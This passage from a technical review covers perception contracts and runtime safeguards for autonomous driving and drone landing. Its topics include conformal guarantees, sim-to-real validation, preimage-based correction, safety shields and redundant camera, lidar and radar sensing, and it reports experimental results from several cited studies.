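An overseer can break exchangeability by editing the policy, even if the camera stays the same. For example, a lane-keeper that steers more gently spends more time near the edge of the lane, where the estimates may be worse. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that changing a controller's safety margins can invalidate a guarantee in this way, and Waite and colleagues assume that all their runs come from the same controller. Detection rates measured separately at each distance, as in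 the YOLO11 study, are more likely to stay valid after an edit, as long as perception depends only on the state. An overseer who expects to revise the policy should therefore collect data over all states, including those the current policy avoids.

### Rare objects

A conformal guarantee limits the error rate averaged over all cases, so it can hold even if the perception module fails every time on one kind of object. For example, if cyclists are 1% of obstacles and the module misjudges every cyclist but nothing else, it violates the contract in 1% of approaches, well within a 5% risk limit.

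*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) cites work on separate guarantees for individual groups. A 5% bound for cyclists alone needs at least 19 approaches to cyclists, which would take about 1,900 ordinary approaches if one in 100 involves a cyclist. Engineers can collect the cyclist approaches deliberately on a test track, but someone must first list cyclists as a group, because a group that nobody has listed gets no bound of its own.

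### Simulated images

Much of this evidence comes from simulators because they make large numbers of runs practical and provide the true state directly. But a guarantee calibrated in the CARLA simulator applies only to that simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) says that differences in lighting, textures and friction rule out rigorous conclusions about the real world from simulation alone. It proposes combining many simulated trials with a small number of real ones to measure how far off the simulator is, though the simulated trials add nothing if the gap is too large.

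Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, train policies in simulation but test each one against data from the real setting before using it. Their guarantee depends only on the real data, so if the simulator is bad, they need more real data but the guarantee is no weaker. Their statistical bound holds at every sample size, so engineers can stop collecting data as soon as a policy passes.

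### An adversary who picks the input

Exchangeability fails completely if somebody chooses the input to cause an error. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that changes too small for people to notice can drastically reduce coverage. Robust versions of conformal prediction enlarge the bound so that it holds for every change up to a chosen size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) also calculates how far the coverage of an ordinary bound can fall, for all sizes of change at once. This calculation is efficient for networks designed so that small changes in the input can change the output only slightly.

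Both methods need a limit on what the adversary can do. A limit that allows only small changes across the whole image doesn't cover an attacker's sticker on the obstacle, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. A planted backdoor may respond to a signal that no calibration run contained.

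## Checks and corrections while the system runs

A perception contract compares an estimate with the true state, which is not available to a car on an ordinary road. If the braking car's module reports a gap of 34 m, the car's software can only calculate which true gaps could have produced that estimate, or compare the estimate with one from another source.

### Acting for the riskiest possible state

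The preimage of a contract M contains every true state in which the contract allows a given estimate:

M⁻¹(ẑ) = {s : ẑ ∈ M(s)}

Suppose the braking car's estimates are never more than 6 m from the true gap. An estimate of 34 m can then come from any gap between 28 and 40 m. The car acts as if the gap were 28 m, the most dangerous of these, and brakes. For this rule, the correction has the same effect as raising the braking threshold from 30 to 36 m. When the estimates are accurate, the car stops 9 to 11 m short of the obstacle instead of 3 to 5 m.

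A contract has to describe the module's errors closely to be useful for correcting its estimates. The loosest contract that protects the braking car is ideal for judging a module, but it allows any estimate at gaps of 27 m or more. An estimate of 100 m could therefore come from a gap of 27 m, so a car that used this contract for correction would brake on an open road.

Miao and colleagues rank states with a risk function J. The function must be chosen so that any action that keeps the system in the invariant I from one state also keeps it in I from every state of equal or lower risk. At each step, the correction finds the riskiest state in both the preimage and I, and gives the policy that state's true features.

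The safety proof assumes that the module conforms to the contract. The preimage then contains the true state, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The policy is safe when it receives true features, so its action would keep the system in I from the chosen state. By the condition on J, the same action also keeps the system in I from the true state.

The condition suits braking, because braking that is hard enough at 28 m is also hard enough at 40 m. It is harder to apply to steering. A car 1.9 m left of centre and a car 1.9 m right of centre are equally close to leaving a 4 m lane, but steering that keeps one car in the lane would send the other out of it. Ranking states by distance from the centre line therefore does not work if the preimage contains both.

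Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another vehicle and stays in its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. They trained a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary at random, on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. Running the network repeatedly on the same estimate gives slightly different states, which together form the preimage.

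With true features, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With camera estimates, it was safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but left its lane or collided in all 45 with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe.

The researchers trace the other 12 failures to preimages that did not contain the true state, which the proof assumes never happens. On test data, the learned preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The correction's success also depended on the policy. With the same perception module, it rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with a simple geometric controller, 12 of 15 with a version of the Stanley controller, and only 6 of 15 with a third controller.

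The 33 rescued runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. The delay was about the same in clear weather, when the car did not need the correction. On one road, the geometric controller took 3.2% longer in all six kinds of weather.

### Measuring again

An earlier form of this idea handles uncertainty by collecting more information. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to output an ellipsoid around each estimate that should contain the true value. The training loss penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ellipsoids, because a large enough one would always contain the true value.

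In a test of the method, a real drone landed on a pad that it located by camera. The drone had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. If the ellipsoid was too large to fit in the box, the drone flew to the ellipsoid's near edge and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 attempts, whereas a version that relied on its first estimate failed in 9 of 10.

Perception was easier here than in a car, because standard software located a printed marker on the pad. Most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. With the delay used in training, the ellipsoid did not contain the true position in 0.19% of measurements. This rose to 11.05% when Sun and colleagues lengthened the camera's image buffer from one frame to five. They also note that a new measurement may not be more accurate. A car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s also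 has little time to take one.

### Allowing only actions that are safe in every possible state

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built one for taxiing in three steps:

1. For each true state and action, calculate the lowest possible risk of leaving the safe states within a few steps, assuming the best actions follow. Allow the action in that state if the risk is at most q.
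2. Use conformal prediction to replace the network's single estimate with a set of states that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Allow an action only if step 1 allows it in every state in the set.

If the set contains both "right of centre, pointing right" and "left of centre, pointing left", the first state requires a left turn and the second a right turn. The shield then blocks every action. The aircraft could stop and call a human operator, much as the taxiing monitor stops it after a forbidden estimate.

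The shield comes with a global guarantee and a local one, which apply to different systems. The global guarantee assumes perfect perception, a safe starting state and no stuck states. The chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is then at most

1 − (1 − q)^n

At q = 10%, the strictest setting in the experiments, this limit is already 88% after 20 steps. Scarbro and colleagues provide no such guarantee for imperfect perception.

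The local guarantee covers one action under imperfect perception. With probability at least 1 − α, an allowed action would carry a risk of at most q in the true state if perception were perfect from then on. This is a goal rather than a proven result, because it requires calibration images from the states the shielded aircraft will visit, and the shield changes which states those are. Scarbro and colleagues suggest repeatedly collecting new images with the shield on and recalibrating, but they have not tested this.

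The experiments used a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft. The robot generally failed less often with this shield than with one that relied on the network's single estimate. It also completed more runs with 95% sets, but with 99% and 99.5% sets it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

### Using earlier estimates

The conformal shield processes each image separately, so it does not use the fact that an aircraft in the middle of the taxiway a moment ago cannot now be at its edge. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) accounts for this by keeping a belief (a probability for every possible state) and updating it after each action and each estimate.

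The update needs the module's error rates in each state, which engineers know only as ranges. The shield therefore tracks all the beliefs that fit those ranges, and allows an action only if its probability of being safe meets a chosen threshold under all of them. The error rates, like the detection rates in the YOLO11 study, can stay valid after engineers edit the policy.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two shields in 200 simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps each, with each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures:

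| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Beliefs with ranges | 32% | 46% | 22% |

At its most permissive, the conformal shield completed 25% of runs and failed in most of the others. A simpler shield that tracks a single belief completed 38% at its best. Neither result would be acceptable at an airport, and both suggest that a shield cannot make up for a network this inaccurate.

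Under imperfect perception, the belief-based shield guarantees a minimum probability that a whole run is safe, but this minimum falls quickly as runs get longer. If every allowed action is safe with probability 95%, a 20-step run is safe with probability at least 0.95^20, or about 36%, provided the true error rates lie within the ranges. In a taxiing test at this setting, 66% of runs avoided failure. The calculation was too slow for two of the four systems that Scarbro and Mangal tried, and the larger of those two had only 344 states.

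### Comparing two perception modules

A second perception module can reveal an error even when no one knows the true state, because if the two modules disagree, at least one is wrong. The designer of the braking car could add a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and change the rule to "brake fully once either estimated gap is 30 m or less". The policy stays readable, and the car fails to brake only if both modules overestimate the gap or miss the obstacle.

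How much this helps depends on how often the two modules fail together. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera-based and a lidar-based detector on the same driving scenes and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one found. The last column below is the product of the two miss rates, the share of objects both would miss if their errors were independent.

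| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At 10 to 30 m, where the braking car has to decide, the lidar found just over half of the objects that the camera missed. Small objects with few laser returns are hard for both sensors to detect, especially far away. The miss rates are high partly because they cover objects all around the vehicle and count badly misplaced objects as missed. They also leave out false alarms.

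Using different networks on the same image also helps, though again less than it would if their errors were independent. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this in a driving simulator, counting missed objects and false detections as errors. One network, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4% of objects. When they added a second network, RT-DETR, both were wrong on 9.6% and at least one on 27.5%. If the networks had erred independently at the same rates, both would have been wrong on at most 3.4%.

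Five different networks were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. One network with five cameras, mounted up to 60 cm to either side of the centre, was wrong in every view on 9.7% of objects. Similar networks shared more errors. YOLOv8n and its relative YOLOv5n were both wrong on 15.6% of objects, while YOLOv8n and the unrelated FCOS were both wrong on 7.8%.

The same pattern appears in ordinary software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 coincident failures among 48 versions of a program written by AI agents. About 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

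No voting rule can correct an error that every module makes, and a poor rule can lose the benefit of having several modules. With five networks, Nagao and Machida raised the standard detection score from 0.522 to 0.563 by accepting any network's detection, but the score fell to 0.410 when all five had to agree. The braking rule with two gaps accepts either module's warning, so a false alarm from either stops the car.

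Designers can reduce shared errors by choosing sensors with different weaknesses. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists fog as a problem for both cameras and lidar, whereas radar is much more resistant to bad weather. The paper also describes faults between sensors. For example, vibration can shift one sensor relative to another, so that two working sensors place the same pedestrian in different positions.

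### Errors that stay the same

The methods differ in what they require and in how they fail:

| Method | What it needs | Cost in caution | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage correction | True states paired with estimates, and a ranking of states by risk | Runs 2.8% longer than with perfect perception | True states outside the learned preimage |
| Inverse contract | True values paired with estimates, and time to measure again | Extra measurements | Changes to the equipment after training |
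| Conformal shield | Calibration images and a model of the dynamics | 85.5% of runs stuck at its safest setting | True states outside the predicted set |
| Belief-based shield | Error rates for each state and a model of the dynamics | 46% of runs stuck in the same test | Errors that persist from frame to frame |
| Second module | Another sensor or network, and a rule for combining them | False alarms from either module | Errors that both modules make |

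The hardest case is a confident estimate that is consistently wrong. Suppose the braking car's module reports 100 m both when the road is empty and when a cyclist is 28 m away. Any correction that uses only this estimate must treat the two situations alike, so the car will brake on every empty road if the preimage of 100 m includes the cyclist, and hit the cyclist if it doesn't.

Using earlier estimates can make this worse. Suppose a module misses an obstacle in 10% of frames and never reports one on an empty road, and a belief-based shield starts with a 50% probability that an obstacle is present. After one frame without a detection, that probability falls to 9%. After three, the shield calculates 0.1%, because it treats misses as independent given that an obstacle is present. But if the module misses the same one in ten obstacles in every frame, the second and third frames add no information,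 and the true probability is still 9%. If the shield allows for a miss rate as high as 17.6%, its estimate after three frames rises only to 0.5%.

Comparing changes in estimated distance with the car's speedometer would catch some consistent errors. For example, the module that estimates distance from width reports three times the true gap to a pedestrian, so its estimate falls by 6 m in each frame while the car travels 2 m. That could be right only if the pedestrian were moving towards the car at 40 m/s (144 km/h).

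The check would not catch a constant overestimate of 5 m, because the estimate still falls by 2 m per frame. If the error was present when engineers collected their data, the preimage covers it and the car brakes in time. If the error appeared later, for example after a software update, a preimage learned from accurate estimates leaves out the true gap. The car can then hit the obstacle unless a second sensor measures the distance.
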